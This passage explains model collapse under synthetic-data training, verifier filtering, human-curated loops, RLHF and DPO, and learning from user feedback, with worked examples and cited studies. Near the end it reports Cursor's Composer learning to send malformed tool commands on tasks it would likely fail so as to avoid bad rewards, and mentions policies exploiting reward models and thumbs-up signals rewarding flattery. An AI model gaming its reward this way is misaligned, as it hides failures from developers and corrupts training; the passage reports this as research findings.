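With 100 samples per generation, the model loses 1% of its remaining variety each time, or about 63% over 100 generations. Rare outputs are the most likely to disappear. A phrase with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, after which no later generation can produce it. Neural networks don't copy frequencies this literally, so the formula describes one cause of collapse but doesn't predict its speed.

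Keeping the old data changes the result. Suppose a model estimates the average noon temperature in a town in June, where single days vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 1 degree. From 100 real measurements, its estimate has an average squared error of 1/100. If the model then generates 100 temperatures around its estimate with the same standard deviation, discards the real ones and refits, it adds another 1/100 of error. Every later round adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit.

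Suppose instead that the model adds each new batch to the pile and refits on everything. The first synthetic batch makes up half of the pile, the next a third, the next a quarter, so each batch moves the estimate less than the one before. The squared error becomes

(1/100) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds 1.64 times its original value. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, cite several studies that establish bounds of this kind for less trivial models. Yet the error also never falls below its starting value. Old data stops the model from drifting away but doesn't tell it anything new.

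### Generate, check, refit

Yi and colleagues analyse a loop that does add outside information. The current model generates synthetic examples, an outside verifier accepts or rejects each one without explanation, and the model refits only on the accepted examples. The verifier may be a person or a stronger model.

Suppose the temperature model starts with an estimate of 19.7 degrees and the verifier accepts any value between 19 and 21. The model's synthetic temperatures scatter around 19.7, so the verifier rejects more values below 19 than above 21. The accepted values average 19.91, which becomes the estimate for the next round. The table shows how the estimate changes over successive rounds with this verifier and two others, assuming each round has so many synthetic values that random variation doesn't affect the result.

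| Verifier accepts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.0 to 21.0 | 19.70 | 19.91 | 19.97 | 19.99 | 20.00 |
| 19.1 to 21.1 | 19.70 | 19.98 | 20.07 | 20.09 | 20.10 |
| 19.8 to 21.8 | 19.70 | 20.50 | 20.71 | 20.77 | 20.80 |

All three ranges contain the true average, so none of these verifiers is plainly wrong. But each pulls the model to the middle of its own range, which Yi and colleagues call the verifier's "knowledge center". With an unbiased verifier, the model ends at the true average. With a mildly biased one, the model comes very close to the true average in the first round, then drifts away and settles at an error of 0.1 degrees, still better than the 0.3 it started with. With a strongly biased one, the final error is 0.8 degrees, which Yi and colleagues count as collapse because the long-run error is larger than the initial one.

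A verifier with only one limit is even worse. If it rejects temperatures above 21 and accepts everything else, each round trims only the top of the distribution. Yi and colleagues prove that in such a case the estimate falls without bound.

Their main theorem extends the two-sided case to linear regression, in which the model learns p coefficients θ and not a single average. Writing θ_c for the verifier's center and θ_k for the model's estimate after k rounds, they show that

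E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + pσ² · Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1) / n_j

where ρ is a number below 1, σ² is the noise in the data, n_j is the number of accepted examples per coefficient in round j, and the sum runs over the rounds so far. The first term shrinks at a steady rate, so the model gradually forgets where it started. The second is sampling noise, which vanishes only if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The true coefficients don't appear in the bound at all. A stricter verifier makes ρ smaller and so speeds up the journey without changing its destination.

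Increasing the number of examples each round matters in practice because many recipes keep it constant. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, prove that with a constant number n per round, the model has at least a one-in-four chance of staying below the best possible reward by a margin proportional to 1/√n, however long it trains. Increasing the number lets it converge. In the simple case they solve exactly, the best schedule multiplies the number by a fixed factor each round, because later rounds need more precision and early errors fade.

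### When a biased verifier is still worth having

Over a single round, Yi and colleagues describe the effect of a verifier as a trade between variance and bias. Filtering makes the new estimate depend less on the accidents of the original sample, which lowers its variance, but it also pulls the estimate towards the verifier's center. For the temperature model, leaving out small terms, the squared error after one round is about

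v/n₁ + b² + v²/n₀

n₀ is the number of real measurements, n₁ is the number of accepted synthetic ones, v is the variance of the accepted values, and b is how far the verifier would move a model that was already exactly right. For the mildly biased verifier in the table, v is 0.29 and b is 0.07.

If synthetic data is plentiful, the first term disappears. One round of filtering then reduces the squared error of a model with 100 real measurements from 0.0100 to 0.0059. With 1,000 real measurements, the same verifier raises the error from 0.0010 to 0.0051. A slightly biased verifier can therefore help a model that has little real data and harm one that has plenty.

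The same pattern appeared when Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator, a variational autoencoder, starting with only 500 real images of handwritten digits. A second network, the verifier, estimated how likely each generated digit was to be real, and they kept the top 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds of retraining, the generator reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. Without the verifier, the images degenerated badly. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved its score, though it still prevented collapse.

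The comparison of 21.17 with 17.56 understates how much real data the method used, because the verifier was trained on 60,000 real images. Its yes-or-no judgments passed some of that information on to the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or decline.

The generator also picked up the verifier's bias. Its FID kept improving, but a second measure, which reflects how well a model accounts for real test images, improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. After 50 rounds it was about 111, compared with 92 for the generator with the full data (lower is better). The verifier rewarded sharp, realistic digits and rejected the kinds that were harder to generate, so the model learned to draw clean digits with somewhat less variety.

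In a language test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on one-eighth of XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The model then summarised the training articles, and the verifier kept the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Over 15 rounds the model improved and then levelled off, while a model retrained on unfiltered summaries showed no clear gain. The verifier relied on the human summaries, so outside information was plentiful here too.

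Yi and colleagues concede that their theorem assumes a single true set of coefficients, and that natural language may have no single "true model", since a text can have many acceptable summaries, for example. Their experiments suggest that models do settle on outputs the verifier favors, but can't confirm the theorem's exact form outside regression.

Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study one that accepts a synthetic answer only if it lies within a distance δ of the truth. A smaller δ leaves fewer examples to learn from, and when the model's errors are large compared with the randomness in its answers, the remaining examples tend to be ones that the model already handles well. If training updates only some of the model's coefficients, a common way to save computation, the error can fall and then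 rise as δ shrinks. Sheen and Zhou also find that moderate randomness in the generated answers can help, because a model that varies its answers sometimes produces one better than its best guess, which the verifier can then accept.

### How many mistakes a verifier can make

Feng and colleagues treat questions with two possible answers and a verifier that passes some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. Let p be the share of the model's synthetic answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right answer, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. After filtering, right and wrong answers stand in the proportion (1 − p)φ to pψ. The right ones are in the majority as long as p is below

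p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

In their idealised setting, with unlimited data and simple linear classifiers, a new model trained on the filtered answers becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold but learns the opposite of the truth above it.

Without a filter, p* is one half. A verifier that keeps 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones raises it to 0.8, so the model could be wrong four times out of five before training failed. A verifier that keeps 8% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones has the same threshold, because p* depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Gupta and Joshi's measure J is the difference between the rates, which is 0.60 for the first verifier and 0.06 for the second. The second verifier is therefore a poor source of reward for each rollout, but it is still usable as a filter if most of the data can be discarded.

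A similar count applies to the primes exercise, where ten rollouts ended in 78 and four in 77. The filtered data will contain more 77s than 78s if the verifier is more than two and a half times as likely to pass a 77 as a 78. A model that checks its own most frequent answers does not provide this advantage. In Feng and colleagues' setting, a verifier identical to the generator agrees with every label, so φ and ψ are both 1 and the threshold stays at one half.

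Feng and colleagues deliberately let a known share of the eigenvalue transformer's wrong answers through the filter. A model trained on ten million unfiltered examples, fifty times the transformer's original training set, performed worse than the transformer that generated them. With perfect filtering, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the old one at a p* of around 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that passes every right answer and slightly more than half of the wrong ones.

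A stronger model isn't automatically a better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a news dataset and had it summarise all the training articles. They then selected summaries by comparing them with the human-written ones, by how probable the newer Llama-3 found them, or by how probable Llama-2 itself found them. Comparison with the human summaries worked best, and an eighth of the data chosen this way produced a better model than the full dataset with its human summaries. Selection by Llama-3 was about as good as random choice, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2. Selection by Llama-2 itself produced a model that outperformed the original model.

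That last result is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the new model's training data drew on more articles. The original model had trained on an eighth of the collection, and the new one trained on examples from all of it. Feng and colleagues point out that the extra articles added new information even though the model wrote and chose every summary. Self-selection brought no gain in the eigenvalue task, where the model picked among its own answers to a given matrix. Feng and colleagues recommend estimating p* on a sample before any training, since a verifier's general ability is a poor guide to its value as a filter.

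### When the right answer never appears

A filter can only choose among the answers that a model produces. If all 16 rollouts end in 78 and the correct answer is 77, the 77 has to come from outside. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya et al., 2025) concludes that outside answers of almost any quality will do, provided that the loop can identify correct answers.

In each round, the model answers every question k times, and a quality check keeps one correct answer to each question the model solved. The unsolved questions go to an outside labeller, which may answer them badly and doesn't indicate which of its answers are right. The next model trains on the kept answers, all the labeller's answers, and all the data from earlier rounds. The labeller's answers have a fixed total weight α in each round, so each unsolved question counts for more when fewer remain. The method resembles boosting,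 an older machine learning technique that repeatedly directs a weak learner to the examples it got wrong.

Suppose the labeller gets at least a share β of its questions right. Amin and colleagues prove that the model will answer a random training question correctly with probability at least 1 − ε after

T ≥ log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, with a small chance of failure that shrinks as T grows. For a labeller that is right only 10% of the time, a target of 95% and α set to 0.05, this comes to 58 rounds. With 1,000 questions, the model would need about 151 attempts at each question per round. Halving the labeller's accuracy roughly doubles both numbers. If β or α is zero, the guarantee disappears altogether.

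In the primes exercise, for example, once the labeller has supplied 77 a single time, the next model gives that answer some probability. With enough attempts, the model generates 77 itself and the quality check accepts it, so correct copies accumulate in the training data in every later round. The labeller's wrong answers do not accumulate in this way.

The theorem's assumptions are strong, despite the phrase "weak data". The quality check has to be perfect, which is realistic for arithmetic but not for essays. The labeller must also answer at least a share β correctly in every set of questions it receives, including the hardest ones left over at the end. Taken literally, this means that if one question remains, the labeller must get it right. The guarantee covers only the questions in the training set. The theorem shows that an outside source of answers needs to contribute very little when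 the outside quality check is perfect, but it does not show that poor data is enough by itself.

### People as the filter

People already filter the output of many image generators. A Midjourney user, for example, types a request, receives four images and enlarges their favorite. Enlarged images have ended up in public datasets, which later models may learn from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) show what happens if a model trains repeatedly on such choices in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

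They assume that each image x has an appeal r(x) and that a user who sees K images picks x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)). If the next model learns the distribution of the chosen images perfectly and K is very large, then

p_next(x) = p_now(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

This has the same form as the sharpening formula for majority votes, except that r comes from people. After t rounds, the result is the same as maximising human preference with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/t, so the penalty weakens with each round. This holds even though users never give a score and the model never trains on the rejected images.

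Average appeal rises each round by an amount that depends on how much appeal still varies among the model's images. The process ends when no variation is left and the model produces only the most appealing of its original images. Suppose users choosing between two styles pick the first 60% of the time, and the model starts by producing both equally often. By the formula, the first style makes up 60% of the output after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten, so the second nearly disappears even though users would pick it 40% of the time. With four images per choice, the change is slower but the end result is the same.

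Mixing in real data at each round prevents the complete loss of variety. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model then stays within a bounded distance of the real distribution while its average appeal remains above the starting level. Real data stabilises this loop, as it does the unfiltered one, but it doesn't provide a way to distinguish honest choices from dishonest ones. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* examines the case of dishonest choices.

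This 2025 paper reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, in which an attacker made some of the choices. Adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

The formula also treats r as fixed, although people's tastes may change with what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences and the model change together, and finds that preferences can drift while variety collapses. The outside signal then depends on the model.

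### How large the outside share must be

Zenil and colleagues approach the question of quantity with a simple mixture. Let P be the true distribution of answers and Q_t the model's distribution after t rounds. In each round, a share a_t of the training material comes from P and the rest from the model:

Q_(t+1) = a_t · P + (1 − a_t) · Q_t

Subtracting P from both sides shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − a_t. After t rounds, the fraction of the initial error that is left is therefore the product

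(1 − a_0)(1 − a_1) … (1 − a_(t−1))

| Outside share in successive rounds | Error left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 60% | 0.6% | none |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 1% | none |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

The shares in the last two rows both shrink to zero, but only the first of these schedules removes the whole error. This is because its shares, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, add up without limit, while the second schedule's shares, 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, add up to less than 0.65. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the outside share must not shrink to zero. The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues describes that claim, which the current version of the paper withdraws.

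Half of the initial error may still be tolerable. In the primes exercise, 62.5% of the model's initial answers were 78 and 25% were 77, the correct answer. If the share of wrong answers were halved, 62.5% of answers would be 77 and about 31% would be 78, so the majority answer would be correct.

The amount of outside data can also grow while its share shrinks, as long as the synthetic data grows faster. Zenil and colleagues show that when each round uses a finite sample, the error disappears if the shares add up without limit and the number of outside examples per round keeps growing. In their example, the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the samples are 4, 9, 16 and so on, which gives 2, 3, 4 and more outside examples per round.

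The mixture assumes that the outside material is a faithful sample of the truth, and it doesn't easily accommodate a proof checker, which can correct a model even when all its training text is synthetic. Zenil and colleagues therefore also compared loops directly, using the hidden rules for sequences of zeros and ones. Each learner started with eight digits and added one in each of 14 rounds. In the closed loop, the learner's current best rule supplied the new digit. In the second loop, the learner received the true digit at a random position. In the third, it received the true digit at the position where it was least certain.

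| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Hidden rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own rule | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| The truth, at a random position | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| The truth, at the most uncertain position | 1.000 | 100% |

The closed loop ended about where it began. All three learners were perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so they would have scored equally on a check of internal consistency.

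The two successful loops received 14 bits of outside information. That was enough because the learners chose among only 11,250 possible rules. Identifying one of them takes about 13.5 bits, some of which the first eight digits had already provided. A language model doesn't choose from such a short list, so this count doesn't apply to it.

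## Human preference feedback as a training signal

Some tasks cannot have an answer key, such as explaining to a twelve-year-old why 1 is not a prime number. People can still say which of two answers they prefer, and they usually find this easier than writing a good answer themselves. Researchers call training a model on these choices reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From one choice to a weight update

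Suppose the policy writes two explanations of why 1 is not prime. Answer A is that a prime has exactly two divisors, while 1 has only one. Answer B is only that mathematicians decided to leave 1 out. A person reads both and picks A.

To learn from this, the training program needs a rule that connects choices with quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer y to a request x a hidden score r(x, y), and sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at

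P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1.1 gives 75%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Developers train a reward model to estimate the hidden scores. In the standard procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the reward model often starts as a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its loss on one comparison is

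loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5. Its predicted probability that the person picks A is then σ(−0.3), or 43%. The person picked A, so the loss is 0.85. The gradient pushes A's score up and B's score down, each with a strength of 0.57, which is the model's predicted probability that the person would pick B. If one step moved the scores by that much, A would have 0.77 and B −0.07, and the predicted probability of picking A would rise to 70%. A real step changes the network's weights, so it also shifts the scores of many similar explanations that nobody has judged.

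Comparisons determine only relative rewards, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes. Adding 10 to the scores of both responses in a comparison would not change the predicted preference, so scores for different requests have no common scale. This caused a problem at Meta, whose training of social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger is described in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). When the team picked the requests with the lowest average scores to find difficult ones, it got four times too many role-play and romantic chats, because long conversations received lower scores regardless of difficulty.

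Training then adjusts the policy to maximise the reward model's output, r, minus the KL penalty. The best policy has the same form as for majority votes: it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. If A and B were the only possible answers and equally likely at first, a reward difference of 0.85 would raise A's share to σ(0.85/β). With β = 1 this is 70%, the same as the predicted share of people who would choose A. With β = 0.1 it is 99.98%, so the policy would almost always give A, even though about 30% of people are predicted to choose B.

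### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same mathematics but skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a request and cancels out of the difference between their rewards. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry loss:

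loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

This loss uses only the probabilities that the policy and its starting version assign to answers. The policy also serves as a reward model, giving an answer a high score if training has made it more likely.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the predicted chance that the person picks A is 50%. To reach 75% with β = 0.1, the odds of A relative to B must grow by a factor of 59,049. The change per token can still be small, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (word fragments). If A is 200 tokens long and B's probability stays the same, each token in A becomes less than 6% more likely on average.

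The gradient of this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer, lowers that of the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the implied reward ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed RLHF with a separate reward model on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO remains in wide use, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls it the foundation for modern preference alignment methods.

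### What comes from the person

A person compares two answers from the policy and chooses the better one. That judgment comes from outside the policy, but most of the rewards the policy receives don't come from a person. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained policies on 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and 369,000 written by a language model. A reward model, which they call a preference model, scored every answer.

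The policy learns mainly from a reward model trained to predict human judgement, and this model can make mistakes that people would not. The two models often start from the same network, so the reward model may also share the policy's errors unless human choices correct them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model, but the problem remains because the policy's own weights determine how a human choice about one request affects its responses to all the others.

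Annotators who compare answers can only choose among those the policy wrote. Lambert observes that a model can still learn from two wrong answers, because one can be better than the other. But if neither is good enough, somebody has to write a better one. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), some of Meta's annotators did this by editing the answer they had chosen, which gave a ranking of three: edited, chosen, rejected.

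### The size of the signal

Suppose that either of two answers is equally likely to be the better one, and that a person's verdict is right with probability p. The verdict then carries

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about which answer is better. A verdict that is always right carries 1 bit, and a coin toss carries none. At 75% the figure is 0.19 bit. This is an upper limit, because the verdict adds less if the better answer was already fairly obvious.

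An accuracy of 75% is realistic. In Anthropic's work, the final preference model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between answers from the earlier models. However, that figure measures how well a model predicts people's judgments, not how accurate those judgments are, and for matters of taste it is unclear what a person's accuracy would mean.

Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its *Llama 2* (2023) chat models. At 0.19 bit each, a million comparisons contain about 24 kilobytes of information. One entry in the five-option answer key that STaR used contains 2.3 bits, as much as about twelve comparisons. This small amount of information can still change a model's behaviour a great deal, because the model can already write both good and bad explanations and only needs to learn which ones people prefer.

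Asking several people about the same pair gives a more reliable label but uses their time less efficiently. If five people judge a pair independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time, and its verdict provides 0.52 bits of information. Five verdicts on five different pairs provide up to 0.94 bits in total.

Results from Meta fit this calculation. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then trained one reward model on only the unanimous pairs and another on one randomly chosen annotator's label for every pair. The noisier single labels were good enough for training, since both models agreed with unanimous test verdicts about 71% of the time, up from 67% before training. However, single labels were too noisy to reveal this improvement in testing. Measured against them, the first model showed no gain and the second gained only about a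 point.

As with a model's own votes, however, asking more people doesn't correct an error that most of them share.

### Why verdicts go out of date

A reward model learns from human judgments of the policy's answers. Training then changes the policy, so the reward model must score answers unlike those it learned from. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) identify this mismatch as a weakness of collecting preferences only once in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The problem is worst among the highest-scoring answers, because training moves the policy towards them but the original data contain few examples of that quality. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models became less reliable at these high scores.

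Results from Meta's chatbots give an idea of how quickly a reward model becomes outdated. Nie and colleagues retrained their reward model as new batches of human comparisons arrived in late 2024, and tested each version on all the batches. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each version agreed with the human choice, using conversations taken from logs.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
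|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September model's agreement with people fell from 72.5% to 57.2% within a month. Measured in bits, its verdicts on the October batch carried a tenth as much information about human choices as before. On conversations that annotators held live with the chatbot, it did no better than chance from October on. Each retraining restored accuracy on the new batch without reducing it on the old ones.

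The changing policy is probably only one of the causes, because the product was also gaining features and the annotators' questions changed somewhat over time. But a developer faces all of these changes together, and new comparisons deal with them all.

### Collecting preferences in rounds

Anthropic's 2022 assistant is an early example of regularly updating preference data. Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new policy on the mixture. Then they repeated the process. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they collected data from several versions of the model at once to preserve some variety.

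To test whether fresh data helped, the researchers trained two models with the same settings and about the same number of human comparisons. The first was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from the earlier models. The second was trained on about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 comparisons of answers that a preference model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 comparisons of answers from the regularly updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. Because the amount of data was about equal, the advantage must have come from which answers people had judged.

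Meta collected its Llama 2 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, each with newer versions of the model. As the model improved, annotators increasingly rated the two answers as nearly equal. Similarly, Anthropic's final preference model agreed with crowdworkers 74% of the time on answers from the earlier models, but 67% of the time on answers from the updated ones. A verdict that is right 67% of the time carries about half as many bits as one that is right 74% of the time, so each round probably yields less information for the same money. One response is to make the task harder, as Meta did for Llama 3 by raising the complexity of the prompts after each round.

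Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training. In each round, the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far, but DPO used only the latest batches. This division makes sense because a reward model needs examples of both poor and excellent answers to score the whole range. DPO directly adjusts the probabilities of the answers in its data, and the current policy might hardly ever write the answers that a much older model gave.

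Wolf and colleagues studied repeated rounds in a simulation, with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. A reward model with seven billion parameters replaced the human annotators. Over four rounds, the small reward models' scores moved closer to the large model's. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some gap remained. Training the reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked best.

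The starting point for each new round of policy training also mattered. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had already learned to exploit its reward model often failed to recover, even with a better one.

### Fresh answers against fixed ones

If the rounds are short enough, the model learns almost continuously. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which the current policy answers one new prompt twice, a judge picks one of the two answers, and both the reward model and the policy are updated before the next prompt.

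*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared three ways of collecting preference choices to train a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the fixed version, the original policy wrote all the answers. The online version updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, and the updated policy wrote the next answers. The third version also selected the pair of answers whose outcome the reward model was least sure of. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it performed as well as the fixed version did with 200,000.

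The tenfold saving combines the effects of fresh answers and of choosing the pairs. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but this extends a fitted curve well beyond their data. Online learning alone did better than the fixed version once they had solved a stability problem. In earlier online methods, performance rose and then dropped steeply. They prevented the drop by adding a small positive constant to the reward for each answer, which was its predicted chance of winning minus one half. They also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, but could not make this competitive.

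Newer prompts also helped with real users. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a chatbot, one on prompts from conversations with its latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a week-long test on randomly assigned users, the first copy raised use per active user by 10.6% relative to the second, and the average share of days on which people used it by 1.6%. Both copies wrote their own replies during training, so the difference came from the prompts.

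*CroCo* (2026) tested whether the answers in a preference dataset have to come from the model that learns from them. EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, improved in 10 of 14 settings when DPO used its own answers. With answers from another model, its gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the answers, not their quality.

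Other results suggest that the advantage of fresh answers is less general. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that preference training works better with other models' answers in an early stage and with the model's own answers later. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that a model's own answers help mainly on tasks such as mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, and make little difference in open-ended writing. Meta's result on social chat, a very open-ended task, seems to conflict with this, but it concerned the prompts and used online reinforcement learning, while *SIMPLEMIX* varied the answers and used DPO.

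The early-stage result has a plausible explanation. A weak model may write two poor answers to a prompt, and people's choice between them teaches it little about what a good answer looks like. Another model's answer can provide a good example. Once the model writes good answers itself, comparisons are more useful if they show which of its remaining habits people dislike.

### People or models as the source of labels

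Collecting new human judgments is expensive. Lambert estimates that using human preference data well costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and says that many new projects use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. Whether they lose much by doing so depends partly on how closely the substitute's judgments match people's as the policy changes.

Before the public launch of its chatbot, Meta had both people and the reward model compare each new version with the previous one. According to Meta's records, people preferred the newer version in 50.2% to 52.5% of cases, while the reward model scored it higher in 53.6% to 57.6%. Both measures showed improvement, but the reward model showed considerably larger gains at each step. Bai and colleagues likewise report that crowdworkers' ratings of policies did not match the preference model's predictions.

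In their simulations, both Wolf and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues took their labels from a large reward model trained on human feedback. Such labels are consistent and unaffected by fatigue, but they could become unreliable when the policy starts to write unfamiliar answers. The experiments can't detect this because they treat the labels as correct. The results are therefore better evidence of how quickly a policy can learn a fixed set of preferences than of how well it would serve people.

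### Feedback from people using the model

Users also judge a model's answers as they work. They accept or delete a suggestion, click a thumbs-up, rewrite a paragraph or complain. This feedback costs little to collect, always concerns a recent version of the model, and comes from people who know what they wanted, whereas a paid annotator can only guess what someone else needed.

However, a user usually sees only one answer, so a thumbs-up can reflect the difficulty or subject of the request as well as the quality of the answer. In a paid comparison, these factors cancel out of the Bradley-Terry difference, as does anything else the two answers have in common. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model trained to predict reactions could therefore do well by recognising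 the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.

The simplest signal is whether the user accepts the model's suggestion. In the open-source example from RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a code editor suggests a completion and records a success if the programmer presses Tab. It records a failure if the programmer does something else or ten seconds pass. The result is used directly as the reward, so the system doesn't need a reward model.

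The company Cursor applies the idea to Composer, a model that edits whole programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects users' responses to the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, and tests the model before release. A new version can go out about every five hours. Controlled tests on users' real work showed modest gains. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

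A developer also has to decide what a missing response means. Cursor at first discarded cases in which Composer sent a malformed command to a tool. Composer then learned to send malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting malformed commands as failures.

Meta was more cautious with signals from users. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and often gave one at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common, so optimising for thumbs-ups would have encouraged long answers and flattery. The team used these predictions only to help select replies for the fine-tuning data, and comparisons by trained annotators remained the main reward. Seven of the eight versions released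 after the launch increased engagement. The best of them increased how regularly people used the chatbots by 8.8% and how much they used them by 19.4%, but more use doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots served people better.

### Learning from follow-up messages

Follow-up messages give more detailed feedback than clicks. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, users tried again and gave feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Only 1.25% contained praise. A system that learned only from praise would therefore miss most of the feedback users give.

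Jin and colleagues used users' complaints to build preference pairs. A model rewrote each unsatisfactory answer in light of the user's message, and a reward model removed rewrites that scored below the original. DPO then treated the rewrite as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. The researchers also gave the model a short description of each user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations.

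They also tested the rewriting method on reasoning, using simulated users and 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had already marked the wrong steps. The simulated user pointed out the suspicious step without correcting it, so the policy had to find the correction itself. After training on the rewrites, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Correctly identifying the wrong step in a ten-step solution provides up to 3.3 bits, as much as about eighteen comparisons at 75% accuracy.

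Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies with YES and then a full sentence, and the user complains. The training program now computes the probability of each token in the reply twice, once as before and once with the complaint included in the prompt. The advantage of token i is

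Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎) ]

where x is the conversation so far, o is the follow-up message, and y₍<i₎ is the part of the reply before token i. Suppose that seeing the complaint raises the probability of the word YES from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.05. The advantages are then +0.05 and −2.48, so training leaves the YES almost unchanged and strongly discourages the rest of the sentence. If the next message is about something else, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing from it.

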